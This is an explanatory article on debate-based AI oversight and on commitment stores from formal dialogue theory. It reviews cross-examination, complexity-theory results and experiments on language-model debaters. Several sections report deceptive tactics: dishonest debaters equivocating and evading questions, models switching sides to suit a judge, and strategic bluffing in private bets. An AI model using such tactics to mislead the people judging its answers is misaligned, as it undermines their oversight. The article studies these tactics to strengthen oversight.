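# Using formal dialogue rules to track whether AI debaters keep their commitments

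## What is debate-based oversight, and what is a commitment store?

Debate-based oversight is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose answers are too hard for people to check directly. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less able or less informed judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the better answer. A commitment store is a running public list of the statements one speaker has committed to in a dialogue. It comes from formal dialogue theory, a branch of logic and argumentation research that describes conversations as games with written rules. A debater may concede a point early in a debate and later argue as though it had not. A judge may miss the change in a long technical exchange, but a commitment store for each debater might expose it.

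### The 2018 debate proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) observed that supervision gets harder in stages. A system can learn some tasks by imitating people. Other tasks are beyond human performance, but people can still recognise success, as with a robot doing a backflip. With still harder tasks, an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to find. A second AI system could point out the flaws, but its criticism might be flawed too, and so might a criticism of the criticism. In a debate, the systems continue this exchange until the remaining disagreement is small enough for a person to settle.

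In a debate, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who said the most useful true things. The reward is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each to maximise its chance of winning. After training, the system can give its answer without holding the debate.

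Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The game continues until one debater no longer expects any further statement to change the judge's mind. It can be short because it follows a single line of argument through a very large tree of possible arguments. Debaters also can't change their answers. If Alice had responded to Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", Bob should win, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. Irving and colleagues grant that this is unnatural among people, who learn from each other as they talk, but they are describing the end of training, when both debaters already use the best arguments available.

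The theoretical case for debate borrows from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let H be a judge that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question q. A judge who checks one proposed answer x can settle questions of the form ∃x. H(q, x), which make up the class NP. Adding one reply from an opponent gives ∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y), meaning that some answer x survives every objection y. With polynomially many turns, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Irving and colleagues present this only as an analogy. Their practical case rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say must be tested by experiment. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI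 Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that the original framework assumed an honest debater able to simulate deterministic AI systems for an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols that require only a polynomial number of steps and also cover systems that behave partly at random.

The one experiment in the 2018 paper used images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels that the debaters revealed one at a time. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar chose the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% if it did not have to settle on one. Holding the liar to one digit therefore helped the honest debater considerably, though the debaters used no language and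 could not lie about a pixel.

The proposal doesn't require anyone to lie, because debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Experimenters usually assign the sides instead, to find out whether the honest side wins. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) assigned sides using pairs of true and false statements about unfamiliar technologies, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters.

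They also ran the usual comparison condition, consultancy, in which a single AI system, the consultant, argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge questions it before deciding. No opponent points out the consultant's mistakes. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human feedback, in which people rate one system's output without hearing anyone argue the other side.

Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a statistically significant change. Because the debate group started lower, comparing these changes somewhat exaggerates the difference between the formats. Their final accuracies differ by about nine points. Results were mixed when weaker AI models judged. Without any induced prior belief, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet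 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

### Commitments instead of beliefs

Kovařík and Carey (2019) brought consistency into the theory of debate in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. They describe two debaters arguing over whether a picture shows a dog or a cat when the judge can inspect only one pixel. One says that a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says that it is the collar of a white cat. They continue until one of them makes a claim that conflicts with their own answer or with a commitment from an earlier argument, or that is specific enough for the judge to check. Kovařík and Carey expect consistency to favour debaters who describe the world as it is, and they consider commitments "critical for the success of debate". However, their mathematical model leaves commitments out, and its debaters only reveal true facts one at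 a time. They refer readers to the literature on formal dialogue for rules about commitments.

That literature goes back to the philosopher Charles Hamblin. In his book *Fallacies* (1970), he proposed studying "dialectical systems", which he defined as "no more nor less than a regulated dialogue or family of dialogues" (quoted in *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'*, 2010). Each speaker has a set of commitments, and every move may add statements to the set or remove them. Walton's *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System* (2011) gives the definition of commitment from Hamblin's 1971 paper on mathematical models of dialogue. A speaker is committed to a statement by making it, by agreeing when someone else makes it, or by making or accepting other statements from which it clearly follows.

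Commitments, as defined here, are statements that a speaker has accepted out loud, whether or not the speaker believes them. Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, notes that an accused person may defend his innocence in court while knowing that he is guilty. Walton and Johnson (2011), in *Special Issue on Charles Hamblin*, contrast commitment with the prevailing model of rationality, in which an agent reasons from its private beliefs and desires.

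This separation suits AI debaters because a judge has no dependable way to find out what a debater believes, and philosophers have not agreed on what belief is. In many experiments, the debater is also arguing for an answer that someone else picked. But anyone with the transcript can check whether it conceded a particular point in its second turn. A commitment store is evidence about consistency, not truth, because a debater that lies consistently will have no contradictions in its store.

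### The parts of a dialogue system

Prakken's *Models of Persuasion Dialogue* gives a general definition of a dialogue system that covers most of the later work. The participants have roles and the dialogue has a purpose. Some systems also include a context, a fixed body of knowledge that nobody may dispute, such as the relevant law in a legal case. The working parts are:

- The topic language contains the statements that the participants argue about, together with the negation of each. A logic determines what follows from what.
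- The communication language contains the moves, such as claiming or conceding a statement.
- The protocol is a function from the dialogue so far to the set of moves that are legal next. It usually includes rules for taking turns.
- Commitment rules, which Prakken calls effect rules, say how each move changes the stores. The new store depends only on the latest move and on the store just before it.
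- Termination rules say when no legal move is left, and the dialogue then ends.
- Outcome rules say what the dialogue has produced. For persuasion this is a winner and a loser.

Prakken says a protocol has a public semantics if the legal moves never depend on what the participants believe. A referee can enforce such a protocol from the transcript alone.

Most dialogue systems share a small set of moves. Cₛ(d) is the commitment store of speaker s after dialogue d. If s then claims φ (move m), the new store is Cₛ(d, m) = Cₛ(d) ∪ {φ}. If s instead retracts φ, the new store is Cₛ(d) − {φ}.

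| Move | What the speaker does | Effect on the speaker's own store |
|---|---|---|
| claim φ | asserts φ | adds φ |
| why φ | asks for reasons for φ | none |
| concede φ | accepts φ from the other side | adds φ |
| φ since S | gives the reasons S for φ | adds S, and in some systems φ too |
| retract φ | withdraws φ | removes φ |

Claiming and conceding have the same effect on a store this simple, although they are different acts. Walton describes an assertion as a strong commitment, which the speaker must defend on request, whereas a concession carries no such duty. To preserve this difference, a record has to mark whether each entry was claimed or conceded. Prakken's basic rules are also narrower than Hamblin's definition, because they add what the speaker stated but leave out most of what follows from it. A conflict between two statements may therefore go unnoticed until someone works out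 their consequences.

In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, the participants' commitment stores determine the outcome. The proponent of a statement wins once everyone is committed to it, and the opponent wins once nobody is. In conflict resolution, a third party may decide otherwise, as when a court convicts a suspect who maintains his innocence to the end. AI debate is a form of conflict resolution because a judge chooses the winner, so a commitment store can inform the verdict but does not determine it.

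### Six types of dialogue

The right rules depend on what a dialogue is for. Walton and Krabbe's book *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995) made standard a classification of dialogues into six types by their goals, which Prakken summarises:

- Persuasion aims to resolve a difference of opinion.
- Inquiry aims at the growth of knowledge and agreement.
- Negotiation aims to resolve a conflict of interest by reaching a deal.
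- Information seeking aims to pass information from one participant to another.
- Deliberation aims at a decision on a course of action.
- Quarrel is a verbal substitute for a fight.

Real conversations mix these types. For example, two people deliberating about a plan may shift to persuasion when they disagree about its likely effects. In this classification, AI debate is closest to persuasion because its reward is zero-sum, and Prakken observes that persuasion between two people is also zero-sum. But the designers want to use debate to find out what is true, which sounds more like inquiry.

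### A short exchange and its stores

Prakken's running example is an argument between Paul and Olga about whether Paul's car is safe. Under the version of the rules in which giving reasons for a conclusion also commits the speaker to that conclusion, the argument, shortened to six moves, changes their commitment stores as follows.

| Move | Paul's store afterwards | Olga's store afterwards |
|---|---|---|
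| 1. Paul claims that the car is safe | safe | empty |
| 2. Olga asks why it is safe | safe | empty |
| 3. Paul gives a reason: it has an airbag | safe; airbag | empty |
| 4. Olga concedes that it has an airbag | safe; airbag | airbag |
| 5. Olga argues that it is not safe, since its top speed is very high | safe; airbag | airbag; not safe; high top speed |
| 6. Paul retracts his claim that it is safe | airbag | airbag; not safe; high top speed |

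Olga's question in move 2 doesn't commit her to anything, but her concession in move 4 commits her to the claim that the car has an airbag. If she later denied this, Paul could hold her to it. At the end, Paul has withdrawn his main claim but is still committed to the claim that the car has an airbag. He has not accepted Olga's view that the car is unsafe, because withdrawing a statement does not mean accepting its negation.

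Paul's final store, in the last row, contains no record that he ever called the car safe. A judge who saw only that store could not tell whether he had retracted the claim or never made it. To follow changes of position, the judge needs the store's history as well as its current contents.

### Contradiction, silent shift, open retraction and equivocation

A store contains a contradiction when it includes a statement and its negation, or several statements that cannot all be true. If Paul had claimed that the car was not safe while "safe" was still in his store, a program could have found the contradiction by comparing entries. Speakers can contradict themselves without changing their minds, because they may not notice that two of their claims conflict. Hamblin's system included a move for this case, called a resolution demand, in which one speaker asks the other which of the conflicting statements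 they accept.

In a silent shift, a speaker makes a commitment and later argues from a position that conflicts with it, without retracting it. Suppose Paul had answered the point about speed by saying that people who buy fast cars accept the danger. He would then be arguing as if the car were dangerous, with "safe" still in his commitment store. The contradiction becomes visible only if someone records "dangerous" as one of his commitments and recognises that it is incompatible with "safe".

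Open retraction can involve just as large a change of position, but the speaker announces the change, as Paul does in move 6. Designers can choose whether to penalize it. The framework in *Commitment in Dialogue* lets speakers withdraw their commitments in some cases and holds them to those commitments in others. The 2018 debate game is far stricter, since a debater who switches to a new argument loses.

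Equivocation is harder to record, because the words stay the same while their meaning changes. If Paul first used "safe" to mean that the car protects its passengers and later to mean that thieves cannot easily steal it, his store would contain one unchanged entry. One therefore has to settle what an utterance means before one can say what it commits the speaker to. *Establishing Commitments Between Ambiguity and Misquotation* (Macagno and Walton, 2017) discusses Bill Clinton's 1998 testimony about an earlier statement that he had had no "sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky. Clinton said that most Americans would take the phrase to mean intercourse. Macagno and Walton argue that, on that reading, he was committed only to a denial of intercourse, which was true.

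Carro and colleagues worried that their AI debaters, which were trained to be truthful, would use ambiguous wording to drift towards a shared position while appearing to disagree. They therefore instructed each debater to keep to one coherent line of reasoning. A commitment store could help check whether a debater had followed such an instruction, provided that someone had first established what the debater's statements meant.

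## Why would holding a debater to its earlier answers favour the honest side?

True statements never contradict each other, so a debater who says only true things will not contradict itself. A debater defending a false answer has to invent details that fit the answer, its earlier statements and anything the judge can check, and any further question may turn up a detail that doesn't fit. Kovařík and Carey expect consistency to favour truthful debaters, though they state this in one sentence and do not prove it.

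### Contradictions and checks

In their example of a picture that shows either a dog or a cat, the judge could settle the dispute over the brown patch, and so pick the winner, by checking one pixel. One debater says that the pixel is white, which it could not be if it belonged to a brown ear, and the other says that it is brown. The debate could have ended sooner if one of them had contradicted an earlier answer.

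The argument is easier to state in the notation of Kovařík and Carey's model, although they do not apply it to commitments. Let W be the set of ways the world might be, and let w be the way it actually is. Let K be the part of W in which all of a debater's commitments are true. New commitments can shrink K but never enlarge it, and if K becomes empty, the debater has contradicted itself. When the judge checks something, the result shows that w lies in some smaller set, e(w).

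If all of a debater's commitments are true, w is always in K, so K can never become empty and no check can count against the debater. A liar's answer is false, so w is outside K from the start. The liar passes the checks only as long as K and e(w) share a world other than w.

A rule against contradictions is therefore not enough, because a liar whose false story is coherent will be exposed only if someone checks the story. Commitments help because they make the story harder to keep coherent and let the judge check more of it. The argument also assumes that everything the honest debater says is true and clear. In practice, honest debaters make mistakes and use words loosely, so they can contradict themselves too.

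Kovařík and Carey's formal results show how a debate without commitments can mislead the judge. In their simplified game, the world is a list of features and each turn reveals the value of one feature. They left out lies about features, reasoning that a lie would never help a debater if the opponent could point it out and the judge could test it. Suppose the question is whether K particular features all equal 1, and they do. The honest debater has to reveal all K features, while a debater who answers "no" only has to spend its turns on irrelevant ones. If each debater has N turns and the answer depends on N + 1 features, the judge's final belief can be as wrong as possible.

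If the debater who answered "no" in this game had to commit to a particular feature that is not 1, the judge could check that feature and settle the question at once. Kovařík and Carey don't prove this as a theorem, but it illustrates why they expect debates to take less time when debaters can make high-level claims and must stand by them.

To model such debates, Kovařík and Carey call for a language that allows abstract claims, and commitment rules like Prakken's. To represent how commitments bear on each other, they suggest a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables whose links show which ones depend on which. The question would be about one of the variables, and debaters would make claims about the variables' values. Kovařík and Carey doubt that this would be practical, because such networks are hard to obtain and take a lot of computation to use. They also set aside much of the research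 on argumentation, partly because it focuses on reasoning in which people can retract claims. But Prakken's systems also allow retraction, so anyone who follows Kovařík and Carey's advice still has to decide when a debater may retract a claim.

### Human debates at OpenAI in 2019

Honest debaters didn't reliably have the expected advantage when people tried debating. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup*, describe work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 in which human experts stood in for advanced AI systems. One debater was always honest and defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges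 to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes with the debate.

At first, debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and the team planned to show the transcripts to online workers. The team then switched to better judges who could talk to the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

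Dishonest debaters won by avoiding definite positions. They ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them or called them too vague to answer. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" density meant and added a question of their own. Judges had trouble tracking which objections the debaters had answered. Debaters often repeated their most persuasive points in slightly different words instead of narrowing the disagreement.

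A written record of open questions and answered objections might have helped with some of this, but Barnes and colleagues instead added structure to the debate itself. Under the rules they arrived at, both debaters start each round by supporting their position with two to four short claims, then object to parts of each other's argument. A debater may concede an objection, which then becomes part of their argument, or challenge it. One of the challenged objections becomes the topic of the next round. The debate ends when no challenged objection is left or it reaches a fixed depth. The judge then decides the whole debate by choosing the winner of the final round, which should be about a very narrow claim.

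These rules made it harder to ignore an objection, but when the honest debater attacked a claim, the dishonest one could still say that it had meant something else.

### Five primes up to 10

Barnes and colleagues use a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to 20 to illustrate the problem. There are eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. The dishonest debater says there are nine, and defends this by saying there are five primes up to 10, when there are four.

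To get five, the debater splits the range in half and counts the number 5 in both halves. It claims three primes between 0 and 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two between 5 and 10 (5 and 7), for a total of five. This works only as long as nobody settles whether "between" includes the endpoints.

| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Primes in that range | Are there two? | Can the halves be added? |
|---|---|---|---|
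| Includes 5 | 5 and 7 | Yes | No, because both contain 5 |
| Excludes 5 | 7 | No | Yes |

The argument fails whether the range includes 5 or excludes it. But the dishonest debater can say that the range includes 5 when the honest debater challenges the count, and that it excludes 5 when the honest debater challenges the addition. More generally, the dishonest debater claims X and argues that X implies Y. On one reading X is true but does not imply Y, and on another it implies Y but is false.

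This is equivocation, so a simple commitment store would contain "there are two primes between 5 and 10" throughout, and no other entry would contradict it.

With primes, the honest debater could ask what "between" means, but physics questions were harder. One debate was about an iceberg with an air bubble in it, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escaped, the iceberg would sink lower and displace more water, so the tub would overflow. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but only enough to make up for the lost air. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement does not change. The tub overflows only if the total increases. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning the honest one was not attacking at the time.

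The honest debater could try to explain this to the judge, but Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations did not work reliably within the 250-character limit. They expected less familiar concepts to cause more trouble. The judge also could not rule against anyone who was ambiguous, because honest debaters would inevitably say ambiguous things too.

### How cross-examination works

The team's solution was to let debaters question an earlier version of their opponent. The procedure is as follows:

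1. A debater picks something that the opponent wrote earlier, such as a claim or an objection, and writes a question about it of up to 200 characters.
2. The question goes to a copy of the opponent as it was just after writing that text. The copy has not seen anything that happened later.
3. The copy answers in up to 200 characters.
4. The debater can repeat the question a moderate number of times, for example ten, with copies that cannot communicate with each other.
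5. In place of an ordinary argument, the debater can show the judge the question and one of the answers.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up the judge's time only when a debater quotes from it.

In the primes debate, the honest debater asks a copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs <, > and =. The copy answers greater than 5 and at most 10. That range contains only one prime, so the honest debater challenges the count. The final round is about whether the range contains one prime or two, which the judge can work out. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have challenged the addition instead.

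The copy can't adapt its answer to the challenge, because it has no information about which challenge is coming. If the dishonest debater's copies all give the same definition, the debater is in effect committed to it, and the honest debater can attack whichever step that definition makes false. If the copies give different definitions, the honest debater can show the judge the inconsistency. In the iceberg debate, defining "the iceberg" as the ice alone leaves the overflow unsupported, while including the air undermines the claim that the whole thing sinks lower, because the air escapes.

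This dilemma has force because Barnes and colleagues tell judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so a debater should lose if there is compelling evidence that it has lied or misled. Judging on that basis is easier than weighing two long arguments. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be false, but honesty only has to beat each dishonest strategy more than half the time to be the best strategy.

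Letting debaters choose which answer to show the judge could hurt the honest side. If an honest debater's copies word a point badly one time in twenty, at least one of ten independent answers will be badly worded about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). An opponent could show the judge only that answer. A judge who saw all ten could more easily tell a slip from a change of position.

Cross-examination is much easier with language models than with people because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, one can run several copies of the same model, or query one model with the earlier messages of the debate removed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a similar description, in which a debater may erase its opponent's memory of the debate so far and ask it to commit to whether a statement is true or false. The answer then goes back into the main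 debate.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues also report that, in theory, cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE, whose problems need only a polynomial amount of memory, to NEXP. Debate without cross-examination can't go further than PSPACE. The judge has to be able to read the transcript, and a computer with about enough memory to store the transcript could work out the result of perfect play by trying every possible debate in turn.

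NEXP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. The proof may be exponentially long, so a judge could never read it. NEXP includes all of PSPACE, and complexity theorists believe it is larger.

A long computation shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose a program takes 2ⁿ steps and its memory at any moment holds more than the judge can read. The dishonest debater describes the program's state at the start, halfway through and at the end, and gives a false final state. If these descriptions were exact, the honest debater could find the half that contained an error, then the faulty half of that half, and so on. Even with n = 100, or about 10³⁰ steps, 100 rounds of halving would narrow the dispute to a single step.

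But exact descriptions would be too long, so the debaters have to use short, ambiguous ones. After a couple of rounds, there may be exponentially many ways to read the description of the middle state. Some fit what came before and others fit what comes after, even if none fits both. As with "between 5 and 10", the honest debater no longer knows which half to challenge.

With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask copies of the dishonest debater from the start of the debate about individual bits of memory, such as the seventh bit after a million steps. If the copies usually agree, the dishonest debater is as committed as if it had written out the whole computation in advance. The honest debater can then repeatedly halve the computation until only one faulty step is left, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If the dishonest debater stands by the bits its copies gave,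 the judge can see that the step is wrong. If it changes one, the honest debater can ask several copies about that bit and will very probably get an answer that contradicts the new one.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. They are copies of each other, and Barnes and colleagues assume that each therefore knows everything the other knows, including how the other would answer a question. Without this knowledge, the honest debater might not know which bit to ask about.

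Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) compares several methods of supervising AI in this way. It explains that if debate reaches a complexity class, a person whose own reasoning takes polynomial time can judge so that a perfectly trained model always answers problems in that class correctly, though the person may still be unable to verify the answers. One commenter objected that nobody could build a machine that plays perfectly on such hard problems, so the proofs do not establish that real systems would be safe. Another replied that it is still useful to know what would happen under perfect play. The objection seems right about what the proofs establish. The PSPACE and NEXP results are better evidence that the rules of a debate favour correct answers than that a trained debater will follow those rules honestly.

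Brown-Cohen and colleagues later showed that cross-examination also helps when the honest debater has limited computing power. Their result covers problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, a much smaller class than NEXP. One debater writes out an entire computation, the other points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that place. If the computation takes T steps and uses S units of memory, the judge must do work on the order of S log T without cross-examination, and l log T with it, where l is the length of one question for human judgement. Cross-examination therefore makes the judge's work independent of how much memory the computation needs. Both protocols need a fixed number of human judgements, however long the computation is.

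They also extended the method to questions on which human judges might disagree. In one example, a debater reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods. The debater has to state how likely a person is to agree that the study is flawed, say 75%. If the opponent disputes the figure, human raters look at that one study, and the debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. Stating a number commits the debater to a claim a judge can test, even on a matter of opinion. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a protocol of this kind, in which the cross-examiner may accept each stated probability or stop the debate and have the judge check it.

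### Comparison with a commitment store

A commitment store and cross-examination both put a debater at a disadvantage if it changes its position. Unlike a store, cross-examination can also produce new commitments, because it involves questioning copies of the debater about things the debater may never have mentioned.

| | Commitment store | Cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Where commitments come from | The debater's own statements and concessions | Answers by copies of the debater |
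| What they cover | Points that came up in the debate | Any point the opponent asks about |
| Equivocation | Leaves the entry unchanged | A question can settle the meaning |
| What it requires | Someone to record and interpret each turn | Copies that have not seen later turns |
| Human debaters | Can use it directly | Can only approximate it |

The commitment store is more useful than cross-examination when a debater has already conceded a point, because the concession is in the transcript and nobody has to ask a copy of the debater what it would have said. If the debater has been vague, cross-examination is better, because the store contains little that a later answer could contradict.

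An opponent could use cross-examination to ask a copy of the debater what "between" means, and the judge could enter the answer in the commitment store. The rules would have to count the copy's answer as a commitment, because Hamblin's definition covers only statements that the debater itself made or agreed to. Barnes and colleagues suggest something close to this, in which debaters could question each other before the main debate to build up a pool of claims that both accept. Their rules also let debaters label a piece of text and refer back to its exact wording, which gives the judge a small part of what a store would provide.

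### Doubts about cross-examination

Barnes and colleagues say cross-examination "seems to help in practice". Their evidence comes mostly from debates within the team, which changed the rules whenever it found a problem and had given up statistical comparisons to work faster. They describe the general argument for cross-examination as "hand-wavy" and list several ways it could fail.

A copy of the debater might evade a question by saying it is badly framed, or that neither of the suggested meanings is right. Such an answer commits the debater to nothing and may not contradict anything. Barnes and colleagues hope the honest debater could rephrase the question and then quote the evasive answers to the judge. They also argue that a debater who refuses to say whether a claim is true should not be able to rely on it later. Still, they think some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat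 the method. Even a debater that answers every question clearly could make an argument so long that neither side can find the flaw in it. Researchers later called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Another worry is that the game may have no equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side would gain by changing. Barnes and colleagues compare it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other. Teammates lose unless they make the same move, but they can't coordinate in secret. If a team settles on rock, its opponents can work that out and play paper. If its members choose at random, they will often fail to match. Similarly, a dishonest debater's copies need to agree with each other without letting the opponent predict what they will say. Barnes and colleagues feared this would make training unstable or produce strange behaviour.

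Li (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, presents a later protocol with a firmer guarantee for problems that people can break down into subproblems in a sufficiently stable way. Being honest and correct is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other does. The previous best protocol for these problems had only a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Li's protocol uses different rules from the 2019 game, so the result leaves open the question about that game.

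People can't make copies of themselves, so Barnes and colleagues also had to find substitutes to use in debates between humans. In one, if a debater's answer about an earlier claim surprises the opponent, the two go back to the round in which the claim appeared, the debater confirms the answer, and they replay the debate from there. This relies on good faith, because a losing debater could abuse it by going back again and again.

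The other substitute, which Barnes and colleagues had not tested, uses two teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while the others debate. If Alice suspects that Bob has adapted an answer to suit the later debate, Bob's partner comes back, sees only the debate up to the earlier claim, and answers the same question. Alice's partner then sees the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which one came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins. The idea is that Alice's partner will be able to recognise Bob's answer if it is suspiciously convenient. However, a reader commenting on the work pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time. Even if a wrong guess lost the debate, a dishonest team with less than a 50% expected chance of convincing the judge would do better to make an accusation and guess at random.

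## Do AI debaters actually shift or contradict what they said earlier?

Researchers who run debates between language models often order the debaters never to give up their answers. In every round of their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues told each debater, "You are not allowed to concede or abandon your assigned statement." Each debater also had to argue from an assigned general belief and never assume the opposite one, even if that belief conflicted with the model's own knowledge.

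In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) used looser rules. Both debaters ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and argued over questions about short stories that the judge had not read. A debater could concede part of its argument, revise its claims or ignore an objection, but it could not change its answer. Chen and colleagues adapted these rules from debates that Julian Michael and colleagues had run with human judges.

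### What the ban leaves to track

Both sets of rules fix each debater's answer, one entry in its commitment store, for the whole debate. A program that only checked for abandoned answers would therefore find almost none, and that would be weak evidence of consistency because the debaters would just be following instructions.

The claims that support an answer can still change. In one of Carro and colleagues' topics, supersonic aircraft, a debater has to argue that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, on the basis that supersonic airliners never existed. Suppose its opponent brings up an airliner that crashed in 2000, and the debater replies that the crash showed how dangerous these planes were. The debater has now accepted that they existed. If the opponent made a resolution demand, asking which of the two statements the debater stands by, the rules would only allow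 the debater to take back the remark about the crash.

The ban probably encourages silent shifts too, because debaters aren't allowed to admit that their answer looks weak. Chen and colleagues' rules let debaters revise their supporting claims without announcing it. A commitment store would therefore have to record the supporting claims, and most of its entries would be assertions instead of concessions. There may be few entries, since Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words, which leaves little room for an early claim to conflict with a later one.

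Researchers could also drop the ban. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a protocol in which two AI consultants work through their disagreement step by step until they reach a consensus, which would be hard to do without conceding anything. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the consultants, the protocol beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but did worse than debate by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger judges. There would be many more concessions to record in this protocol than in a standard debate.

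### Why a model might change its position

A model can end up in conflict with its earlier statements for at least four reasons:

- In a lapse, the model loses track of something it said and contradicts it by accident.
- In drift, the model's answer to a question changes as the conversation goes on, although nobody has argued against it.
- In yielding, the model gives way because another speaker has pushed it, with or without a good argument.
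- In strategic shifting, the model changes its position because the new one is more likely to win.

In all four cases, a commitment store can record a change that appears in the transcript, but not the reason for it. The reason matters because a reminder might prevent a lapse, but a strategic debater already knows what it said.

### Evidence from debates

Debate studies mostly report who won, how accurate the judges were, or how confident the debaters were. None of the studies described here includes a count of self-contradictions among its main results, so it is still unclear how often debaters contradict themselves in oversight debates, and the closest evidence is indirect.

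In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates between ten language models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on six policy motions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, the model placed a private bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning and explained the bet in a private note.

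The average bet rose from 72.9 after the opening to 77.7 after the rebuttal and 83.3 at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both models bet more than 75 at the end, although only one of them could win. Bets also rose when models debated copies of themselves, from 64.1 to 75.2. Even when Prasad and Nguyen told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average bet rose from 50 to 57.1.

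None of these results shows a debater contradicting itself. A debater can raise its bet from 73 to 83 without withdrawing anything, and the bets that add up to more than 100 come from two different debaters. But they suggest that models are bad at noticing when their side of an argument is getting weaker. If so, models are unlikely to retract a damaged claim unless someone makes them.

Prasad and Nguyen also tested whether models report their confidence differently in public. When copies of a model could see each other's bets, the average opening bet was 63.5, almost the same as the private average of 64.1. Among the notes that gave a number, 20.4% didn't match the bet when bets were public, compared with 17.6% when they were private. In some notes, the model described betting differently from its own estimate for strategic reasons. This is weak evidence that models bluff more when an opponent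 is watching, because the gap is small and fewer than half of the notes gave a number.

Prasad and Nguyen mention in passing a result that may be more relevant. They tried adding a fourth round but couldn't draw firm conclusions, because most of the models had trouble staying coherent over the longer text. Contradictions may therefore become more common as debates get longer, although a model can be incoherent without contradicting itself.

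Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, looked at whether debaters argue for what they believe. They started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question several times, then again in different words. On more than half of the questions, at least one model did not keep to its stance after the rewording, so the researchers dropped those and kept the other 145. The models answered in separate conversations, though, so none was contradicting its own transcript.

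For the remaining questions, the team treated a model's usual stance as its prior belief. They described to the model a judge who would probably disagree with that belief, and asked it to choose a side to argue. For a model that usually ranked duty above revenge, for example, the judge was a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. The models switched sides far more often than when they were told nothing about the judge (p < 0.0001).

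This apparent strategic shift happened before the debate started. The model had not yet told the judge anything, so its commitment store would have been empty. During the debate, the prompt forbade the model to concede, as in the team's 2026 experiments.

The models won more often when they argued for their prior beliefs. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which side the model believed, it rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. So a judge can't reliably tell from the quality of the arguments that a debater is defending a side it doesn't believe.

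### Contradictions in interactive stories

Studies of other long conversations do count contradictions. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) built something close to a commitment store for interactive fiction. One language model narrates a story based on a film. Another plays a character and tries to break the plot, for example by rushing ahead in the story or accusing someone before there is any evidence.

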